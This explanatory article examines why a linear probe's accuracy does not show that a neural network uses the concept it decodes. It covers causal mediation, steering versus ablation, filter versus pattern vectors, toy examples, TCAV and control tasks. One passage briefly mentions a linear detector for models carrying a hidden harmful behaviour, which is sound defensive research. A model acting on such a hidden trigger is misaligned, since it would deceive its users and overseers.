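# Goodhart problems in interpretability: probe directions that track a concept without causing the behaviour

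## What a probe reads and what a model uses

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its most common tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or which language it is in, from the numbers the network computes along the way. Probes often succeed, but their success doesn't show that the network relies on the property, because a network can carry information that its later computation doesn't use. Inferring reliance from a probe's success is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people select on it.

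### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and for every token the model holds a vector of numbers, its activation at that point. Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model that comes up again below, has 24 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers each. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the activations form a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, write this out as an equation, which in simplified form is

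*activation at layer n = input embedding + everything that layers 1 to n have added*

where the input embedding is the vector with which the token enters the first layer. The sum matters for what follows. Something that layer 5 wrote for use in layer 6 may still be in the stream at layer 20, and a probe at layer 20 can find it there whether or not any later layer reads it.

An activation with 2,048 entries is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, and an activation's component along a direction is the dot product of the two. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a component of 0 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). A single neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts,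 so researchers now often look for concepts along directions that combine multiple neurons.

A linear probe computes *w* · *h* + *b* for an activation *h*, where *w* is a weight vector and *b* is a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. To train one, researchers run labelled examples through the network, record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and adjust *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the labels. Training the probe does not change the network. The probe's direction is *w* scaled to length one.

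*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical probing experiment, whose method it compares to decoding brain scans. Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to language models, recorded the activations in the intermediate layers and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of statement apart. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions. The text then says that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle steps. The experiment shows that a classifier can tell true from false at those layers, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

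Accuracy and AUROC are two common scores for probes. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples (ones not used in training) that the probe labels correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations on held-out data.

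A probe's score means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. One comparison is with a probe trained on a network with randomised weights, from which it can still extract a good deal. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another, which is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels that it can only memorise, and subtract that score from the real one. Checks like these help to establish that the information is in the activations, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

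### Mediators

Saying that a model uses a concept is a causal claim. The vocabulary for such claims comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for finding how a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) and explained it with a medical example. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects their recovery. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on the patient passes through it.

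A network's input affects its output through internal variables. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. Researchers can test whether a neuron carries this change by keeping "nurse" in the prompt, setting that neuron alone to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and running the rest of the network. If the ratio changes, the neuron is a mediator. The section on partial explanations discusses how to divide the change between this route and all the others. The experiment is cleaner than a drug trial because researchers can run the same sentence under any number of interventions, but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

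*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) organises the whole field around the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an event E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not. A candidate cause can be anything inside the network, such as a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), a full layer, or a direction. A researcher can list all the neurons in a model and test them one by one, but there is no such list of directions, so researchers need a method from outside the network to choose which ones to test. A probe is one such method.

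Whether a model uses the concept that a probe reads affects how the model will behave on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. A probe for toxicity might score well in both cases, but only the model that relies on toxicity is likely to refuse the right requests elsewhere.

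### Reading, pushing and removing

When researchers report that a model "represents" a concept along a direction, they may mean any of three things: that one can read the concept there, that pushing activations along the direction changes the output, or that removing the direction changes the output. These claims require different experiments, and some can be true when others are false.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested all three on one direction. The paper is a small, single-author preprint on models of one to two billion parameters, but it shows the differences well. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav took activations from English and Chinese sentences and picked, from 150 candidate directions, the one along which the two languages were furthest apart. The candidates came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation,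 so the method is similar to a probe but doesn't train a classifier. Because the direction was chosen this way, a sentence's language can be read along it.

Srivastav pushed the model along the direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model was answering. Given English prompts, the unmodified model wrote no Chinese. With a strong push at layer 18, Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output, compared with 2.7% for a push of equal size in a random direction. Pushing the opposite way at the same layer turned Chinese answers into English ones.

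Removing the language direction had effects that the pushing experiment gave little reason to expect. On Chinese prompts, Chinese characters made up 0.890 of the unmodified model's output. Deleting the activation's component along the direction in the early and middle layers did not change this fraction. Only deletion at layer 24, the last, lowered it, to 0.176, and the model then fell back on English. Later layers may write the deleted component back into the stream after an earlier deletion. For that reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed its direction at all 80 layers of the model it studied. The result at layer 24 of Qwen is also hard to interpret, because pushing there tended to make the model repeat itself.

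Removing a component (ablation) gives evidence about necessity, and pushing a feature (steering) gives evidence about sufficiency. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither experiment quite establishes necessity or sufficiency in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that ablation suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs and steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context. Steering may also bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature.

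The size of a steering vector affects what the experiment can show. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines published steering that adds a vector about twice as long as the activation, which carries the network far outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. A vector that large can change the output through computations that natural variation along the direction never triggers. The paper concludes that steering tests control, and that sufficiency and use need their own tests. On removal, *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that a probe direction is one linear decoder among many, so deleting it can leave the concept readable along others. If that happens, the experiment has not made the concept unavailable and cannot show whether the model needs it.

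*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and spoken or written instructions, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after a deliberate change to the input, such as an instruction to pick up a blue bowl instead of a red mug. A probe that relied only on the red mug in its training examples would fail this test. Even strong decodability does not show whether the robot acts on the signal.

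### Probe accuracy as a proxy

In the terms of Goodhart's law, the target is the statement "the model uses this concept here" and the proxy is the probe's accuracy. The selection happens when researchers fit the probe, since training searches for whichever weight vector best predicts the labels, and again when they choose the layer with the highest score. The model's output plays no part in either step. (The law has several variants, which matter once people use the direction to steer or train a model.)

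*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the greatest capacity to affect later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the restricted probes were much better for steering. This indicates that the unrestricted probes gained their last few points of accuracy largely from directions that barely affect later computation.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of many simpler parts) to break down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. Removing features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and removing random features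 flipped it in 1%. This result comes from a single preprint and covers one probe on one model, but it suggests that a probe direction can mix parts that the model uses with parts that it does not.

This worry is almost as old as probing. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems used to represent words. Researchers wanted to know what information these opaque representations contained, and some went on to infer how the model worked. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an influential example involving BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for surface features, grammar and meaning did best at successively later layers, and researchers took this as evidence that BERT processes language in that order.

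Hupkes and colleagues warned in 2018 that a complex probe might infer "features that are not actually used by the network", so they preferred linear probes. A linear probe is less able to work out the property by itself, but it can still read information that the network doesn't use.

Belinkov traces the problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train a network on its own task, freeze it, and then train the probe on a different task, so the probe's score does not reflect the original task. In early work, Belinkov writes, the model's use of what the probe found was "largely taken for granted". The first attempts to test this by intervention produced results that conflict less than they seem to, because one team adjusted the model's activations and the other removed information from them. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations, saw the model get better at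 matching verbs to their subjects, and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech and found that removing a property the probe could read accurately did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much.

Published guidance, at least, is now more careful. Barez and colleagues list the claim that "the model uses *P*" among the inappropriate uses of a probe, and recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to test. They also defend probing when the only aim is detection. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour, and it identified the inputs that triggered the behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. For a detector like this, it may not matter whether the direction has any causal effect.

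It is harder to say how common overclaiming still is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that four language models rated up to 186 claims from interpretability papers and judged between 34% and 51% of them to go beyond their evidence. The raters agreed only moderately, and the percentages cover every kind of overclaim, including inferring causation from a probe.

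A probe direction that the model does not use is like a barometer. The needle drops as low pressure moves in, so anyone watching it can forecast rain fairly well. But turning the needle to "storm" by hand does not cause rain, and removing the barometer does not prevent it.

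## How fitting a probe picks a direction

Fitting a probe does not use the model's output, so the probe's direction depends only on how the activations vary and how they vary with the label. For a probe fitted by least squares, a short formula gives this direction exactly. Researchers can use the formula to compare the probe's direction with two others that are easy to mistake for it: the direction in which activations shift when the concept changes, and the direction in which changing the activations affects the model's output.

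### What least squares selects

Let *h* be an activation and *y* its label, which is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose that the researchers have subtracted the averages, so that *h* and *y* both have mean zero and the probe needs no constant *b*. Least squares chooses the weight vector *w* that makes the average of (*w* · *h* − *y*)² as small as possible. Multiplying out the square gives

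*average error = wᵀΣw − 2(w · c) + average of y²*

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average of *hᵢhⱼ*, which is large when coordinates *i* and *j* tend to rise and fall together. The vector *c* holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label, so its entry *i* is the average of *hᵢy*. At the minimum the derivative with respect to *w* is zero, so 2Σ*w* − 2*c* = 0, and therefore

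*w = Σ⁻¹c*

The best *w* can differ from *c* because it is a compromise between two terms in the error formula. Lining *w* up with *c* makes the second term large, which lowers the error. But the first term, *wᵀΣw*, is the variance of the probe's output, and it raises the error if *w* points in a direction where activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

For a label with two values, *c* points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. If the two sets of examples differ only in the concept, *c* is the pattern, the vector by which activations shift when the concept changes. Confounded labels break this condition. Rearranging the formula gives *c* = Σ*w*, so multiplying a weight vector by Σ turns it into a pattern.

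The method researchers use determines which of the two vectors they get. Subtracting one class average from the other gives an estimate of the pattern, while logistic regression, which fits the probability of the label, gives a weight vector. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but given enough data, it converges to the same direction as least squares when the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Two teams using different methods could therefore report different vectors as "the truth direction" of the same model at the same layer.

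### Case A: a weight on pure noise

Two toy models show how far apart the vectors can be. In both, the activation has two coordinates, and the model outputs the sign of the first. The concept *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *n* is standard normal noise independent of *z*.

In case A the activation is *h* = (*z* + *n*, *n*). When *z* is +1, the model is correct if *n* is greater than −1, which happens 84% of the time. By symmetry, the model is also correct 84% of the time when *z* is −1.

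To find the probe, start with the covariances. The first coordinate has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and the second has variance 1. Their covariance is 1, because they share *n*. So Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The average of (*z* + *n*)*z* is 1 and the average of *nz* is 0, so *c* = (1, 0). The equation Σ*w* = *c* then reads

*2w₁ + w₂ = 1*
*w₁ + w₂ = 0*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *w₁* = 1, so *w₂* = −1. The weight vector is (1, −1), while the pattern is (1, 0).

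The probe computes (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z* and is right every time. It gives the second coordinate as much weight as the first to cancel the noise, although the second coordinate holds no information about the concept.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives essentially this example for brain recordings. One sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Anyone who reads its weights as a map of the brain signal will place the signal at a sensor that never picked it up. Non-zero weights on both sensors show only that at least one of them carries the signal.

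The probe direction *w* is called a filter because it has to pass the signal and block the noise. It passes the most signal when it points along the pattern, but to block the noise it has to turn away from the pattern, towards being perpendicular to the strongest noise.

The uninformative channel can receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, the classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

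Haufe and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data and appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor made up 60% and appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and the rest was noise. They trained logistic regression classifiers on 100 simulated datasets and compared the weights with the true signal pattern. The correlation was only 0.44 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and 0.65 or 0.76 with two common kinds. The classifiers consistently put large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. Multiplying the same weights by the covariance matrix raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99.

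This conversion works for any linear probe, however its weights were found, but the resulting pattern is only as accurate as the probe's estimate of the signal. For a least-squares probe, the conversion returns *c* (up to scale), which researchers could have computed one coordinate at a time without training a probe.

Which vector is better depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon deciding where to cut with an engineer building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate. The engineer needs accurate decoding and can use the filter without knowing where its weights fall. The surgeon needs to know where the signal is, and might remove the wrong tissue if guided by the filter.

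### Case B: a copy that the model ignores

In case B the activation is *h* = (*z* + *n*, *z*), and the model still outputs the sign of the first coordinate. The second coordinate is now an exact copy of the concept.

The covariance matrix is the same as before. The variances are again 2 and 1, and the covariance is again 1, this time because both coordinates contain *z*. But both coordinates now vary with the label, so *c* = (1, 1), and the equations become

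*2w₁ + w₂ = 1*
*w₁ + w₂ = 1*

Subtracting gives *w₁* = 0, so *w₂* = 1. The weight vector is (0, 1) and the pattern is (1, 1). The probe reads only the clean copy and is again right every time, while the model reads only the noisy copy and is still right 84% of the time.

In case A, converting the weight vector into a pattern would identify the coordinate that the model uses. In case B, the same conversion gives both coordinates equal weight. This correctly shows that both carry the concept, but it doesn't show which one affects the output.

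### The gradient of the output

What the network uses depends on the layers after the probed one, which do not affect Σ or *c*. The relevant quantity is the gradient *g*, the vector of changes in the model's output per unit change in each coordinate. A small change *d* in the activation changes the output by about *g* · *d*. In the toy model, the sign function only turns a score into an answer, so the useful gradient is the gradient of the score. The score is the first coordinate, so its gradient is (1, 0) in both cases.

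| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (*z* + *n*, *n*) | (*z* + *n*, *z*) |
| Weight vector | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient of the model's score | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Accuracy of the probe | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model | 84% | 84% |

Case B also shows how choosing a direction by its accuracy can lead to a Goodhart problem. Suppose a researcher classifies activations by the sign of their component along each of three directions. The direction (1, 0), which the model uses, scores 84%. The pattern (1, 1) gives 2*z* + *n* and scores about 98%. The direction (0, 1), which has no effect on the model, scores 100%. The more accurate the direction, the less closely it matches the gradient. The directions also differ in how deleting them affects the model, as shown in the section on ablation.

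Haufe and colleagues assumed that researchers observe brain activity and want to know where it reflects some condition. In optogenetics, by contrast, researchers use light to control neurons and then watch what the animal does. Haufe and colleagues wrote that interpreting such an experiment requires a model of how the behaviour depends on the activity. Ablation and steering are experiments of this kind, because researchers change a network's activations and observe its behaviour.

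In a real network the gradient changes from input to input, so researchers have to summarise it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points in training. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity. They took the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to its activations and measured what share of its squared length lay within the directions each probe reads. A random set of directions would on average capture a share equal to its number of dimensions divided by that of the activation. They compared each probe with this baseline, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels.

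After the first few dozen training steps, about 90% of the measurements were above zero, so the probes were picking directions that had something to do with the model's predictions, unlike the probe in case B. But while the probes' scores mostly kept rising throughout training, the gradient's share peaked early and then declined for part of speech and some other properties. A rising probe score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the predictions depend on the directions the probe uses. The share can fall even if the model still uses a property, because it also falls when the predictions become more sensitive in other directions.

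### Concept activation vectors

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a popular method that Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, combines a probe with a gradient. Researchers train a linear probe for a concept, such as stripes, and use its weight vector as the concept activation vector. Then, for each image of one class, such as zebras, they compute the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the model's output for that class. The TCAV score is the fraction of these images with a positive dot product. A score near 0.5 means the concept has little consistent influence on the class.

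TCAV gives different answers depending on which vector goes into the dot product. In case B, the gradient times the weight vector is (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0, which suggests that the model is insensitive to the concept. The gradient times the pattern is (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. The pattern gives the better answer to whether the model is sensitive to the concept, because changing *z* changes the model's score through the noisy copy. The zero is correct for the narrower question of whether the model uses the coordinate that the probe reads.

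*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a model can appear to respond to a concept that has no effect on its output. The model is linear with weights (1, −1), and the concept shifts activations along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the weights. The researchers added noise along a line and varied the line's angle. The sensitivity computed with the pattern was zero at every angle. The sensitivity computed with the probe's weight vector changed with the angle, because fitting the probe tilted that vector away from the noise.

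Weight vectors also depend on units. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the coordinate carrying the concept by 1,000, logistic regression gave it a proportionally smaller weight, because a larger number needs less weight to have the same effect. The classifier's direction therefore turned away from the concept, even though the concept had become much more prominent in the activations.

They then compared the pattern and the weight vector in trained image models. In a dataset of skin photographs, they added a timestamp to some of the images. Since they could produce each image with and without the timestamp, they could measure how it changed the activation, and they took this difference as the true concept direction. They did the same with hand X-rays that they had brightened and with synthetic pictures of birds whose parts they could swap. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network,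 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction, while the weight vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

The comparison of directions favours the pattern by design, because Pahde and colleagues defined the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept. For a binary label, the pattern is the difference between the averages of such activations. Their TCAV test on the bird pictures is more independent. Each of ten bird species had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random, so an accurate model had to use the defining part. The test scored each vector by how far its TCAV result was from 0.5, the value for no influence. The pattern got the maximum score in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and the weight vectors scored lower. In ResNet18, all the vectors got the maximum.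 These results are for image models, and Pahde and colleagues recommend weight vectors for detecting a concept.

### Directions for measuring and directions for intervening

In a language model's final layer, researchers can write down the gradient without fitting anything. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* to separate two meanings of the claim that models represent concepts as directions. One is that a direction measures the concept, and the other is that adding a direction changes the concept.

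At its last step, a language model has a vector *λ* for the text so far and a fixed vector *γ* for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(*λ* · *γ*). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

*log-odds of "queen" over "king" = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))*

So the gradient of these log-odds is the difference between the two word vectors. If the differences for pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "queen" and "king" all point the same way, that shared direction measures gender in the model's output. Park and colleagues regard it as an ideal probe. If the French texts in a fitted probe's training data were mostly about men, for instance, the probe's direction could reflect that correlation, while the direction from the word vectors would not.

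Changing gender alone takes a different vector, one that raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of other concepts, such as French over English. This vector therefore depends on how the model measures those other concepts. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the model measures gender along (1, 0) and language along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to *λ* raises both log-odds by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises gender by 1 and leaves language unchanged, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.

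Finding this direction from prompts is hard because it requires pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Park and colleagues computed it from the measuring direction, which they multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the output word vectors. They assumed that concepts which can vary freely are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their formula resembles the one Haufe and colleagues use to turn a weight vector into a pattern, since both turn a vector for reading into a vector for shifting, but Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the activations.

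They tested the theory on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts. For every concept except one (the relation between a thing and its part), held-out word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also distinguished French Wikipedia text from Spanish, although it had not been trained on text. When they added the intervening direction for gender after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and when they added more of it, "king" dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king", which measure capitalisation, barely changed.

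It is disputed whether the unaffected concepts confirm the theory. Park and colleagues showed that the directions for most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular when they measured angles with the inverse covariance matrix. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, argues that directions are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere under this measure, including where they shouldn't be. The objection also weakens the capitalisation result. At the final layer, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with a difference of word vectors, so the finding that gender left capitalisation alone restates that the two directions are perpendicular under this measure. The alignment of the held-out word pairs is better evidence, because random pairs did not show it.

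Park and colleagues did not study the middle layers, where most probing takes place. Activations there affect the output through later layers, so the gradient of the output with respect to them can't be read from a fixed list of word vectors.

### When the vectors agree

The weight vector and the pattern point the same way exactly when *c* is an eigenvector of Σ, so that multiplying it by Σ doesn't change its direction. This happens when all coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, and in some other cases. For example, if the second coordinate of case A held its own independent noise, Σ would have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and *w* would be (½, 0). With no shared noise to cancel, the weight vector, the pattern and the gradient would all lie along the first axis. Haufe and colleagues say that uncorrelated channels hardly ever occur in brain data. Uncorrelated coordinates are unlikely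 in a residual stream too, since every layer adds to the same coordinates.

Regularisation can bring the weight vector closer to the pattern. A common penalty adds a multiple *k* of the squared length of *w* to the error, which changes the solution to (Σ + *k*I)⁻¹*c*, where I is the identity matrix. As *k* grows, Σ matters less and the solution turns towards *c*. With *k* = 9, the weight vector is proportional to (10, −1) in case A and (9, 10) in case B, close to the respective patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1). However, researchers usually choose *k* for accuracy on held-out data, so a published direction's position between the unregularised weight vector and the pattern is partly a by-product of tuning.

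Whitening the activations, which means transforming them so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, makes *w* and *c* equal. The angle between the weight vector and the pattern therefore depends partly on the coordinates. Park and colleagues point out that training does not determine a unique set of coordinates, because one can transform *λ* and apply a compensating transformation to the word vectors without changing any output probability. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the claim that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered equivalent. The dot product of the gradient with the pattern is the same in all coordinates, so it is safer to report than the angle between two directions.

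None of these adjustments uses the gradient, so any that aligns a probe's direction with it does so by luck. A probe's weight vector does match the gradient when the rest of the network computes the best linear prediction of the same label from the same activations. This is most plausible near the output, for a label the model was trained to produce. The toy model fails this condition in both cases, because it is right 84% of the time when its activations would allow 100%. A probe that is much more accurate than the model at the model's own task is therefore probably reading something the model does not use in the same way. Equal accuracy would not show that they read the same thing, because a probe could also reach 84% by reading a second noisy copy of *z* with independent noise.

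## Why a property can be decodable and unused

In toy case B, the probe reads a clean copy of the concept that the model does not use. In trained networks, a gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses has at least four causes. The probe may have learned the labels itself. The activations may carry input information that the task never needs. The probe may read a decision at a place where the decision no longer affects the output. Two labels may also coincide throughout the training data, so nobody can tell which one the probe has learned to read. Several of these causes can apply to the same probe, and each needs a different check.

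### The probe learns the labels itself

*word → activation → output*
*word → activation → labels that the probe has memorised → prediction*

Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. If the activation reveals which word it belongs to, the probe needs no grammatical information from the network. It can memorise the usual label of each word in its training set and repeat that label on new sentences. Held-out accuracy doesn't expose this, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

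In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be this way. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Almost all of its gain was on the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, with little loss of accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to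 restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a network seems to hold a property. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer didn't represent grammar any better. On an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors, the probe was 96.3% accurate, almost as accurate as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

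*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single tag. This removes the ambiguity found in real language, so a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. In its experiments, that accuracy was substantially lower on a model with random weights than on a trained one. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations make words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too flexible.

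Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on whether a probe's high score comes from the activations or from the probe itself. But even a probe that passes this check can decode a property the network never uses.

### The activations carry information the task does not need

*input → features the task needs → output*
*input → property the task does not need → probe*

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network drops information it can't use. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a version of the training data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained other networks on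 an equally large sample of ordinary examples.

They then probed both sets of networks for tense. In one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. They made this comparison in four kinds of network for three properties: tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. The two accuracies were within three percentage points of each other in all twelve comparisons. Memorised words can't explain the probes' accuracy, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences.

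Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, probing accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So when a probe finds a property in a network, the network may have inherited it from pretrained embeddings rather than learned it from its task.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task in which the irrelevant property varied, which addresses the objection that a network has no reason to discard a tense that never varies. They trained networks to classify whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* varied throughout training and never helped with the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller activation vectors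 solved the task equally well, and the probe recovered less information about the *c* from them. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it. These networks were small and predate most current language models, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the exact figures may not carry over to linear probes on transformers.

Needed and unneeded information are harder to separate in a language model, because almost any property of a text might help to predict some later word. A property can still be irrelevant to the next word. For example, after a neutral report that quotes an insult and continues "The platform", a model may detect the toxic content and simply predict "removed".

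In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the internal features that contribute to a probe's score from those that contribute to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's most likely next token. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. Some features fed both, and removing them changed the token in 38% of cases, so the separation was incomplete. It was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the token in 25% of cases. The test covers only one token, so it can't rule out that the model uses the toxicity information several words later.

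In the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analysed, a feature's importance to the probe was also a poor guide to its importance to the model. Only 22 of the 200 features most closely aligned with the probe were among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's score by 24%. Removing the shared features shifted it by only 5% but flipped many more of the model's answers.

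### The probe reads a decision after it has had its effect

*input → decision → output*
*decision → copy that nothing reads → probe*

A probe trained to predict a network's answer can succeed wherever the network has copied that answer, even if no later computation uses that copy. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such unused copies in a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches. At each layer, it holds one activation per patch and one for an extra token called CLS, from which it produces its final answer. They trained the network to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes on held-out images.

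They tested each kind of token in two ways. They used a linear probe to try to read the total count from a single token's activation. They also copied that token's activation from a run on one image into a run on another, and checked whether the answer moved towards the count in the first image. In the simplest case, one image contained shapes A and B, and the other contained only A.

In the final layers, the probe read the count from a shape's token with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the token had no effect on the answer. By then the count had reached the CLS token, and the network no longer took it from the shapes. A probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the layers in between were still writing new information into the CLS token, which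 would reduce the effect of anything copied there earlier. They call this explanation preliminary.

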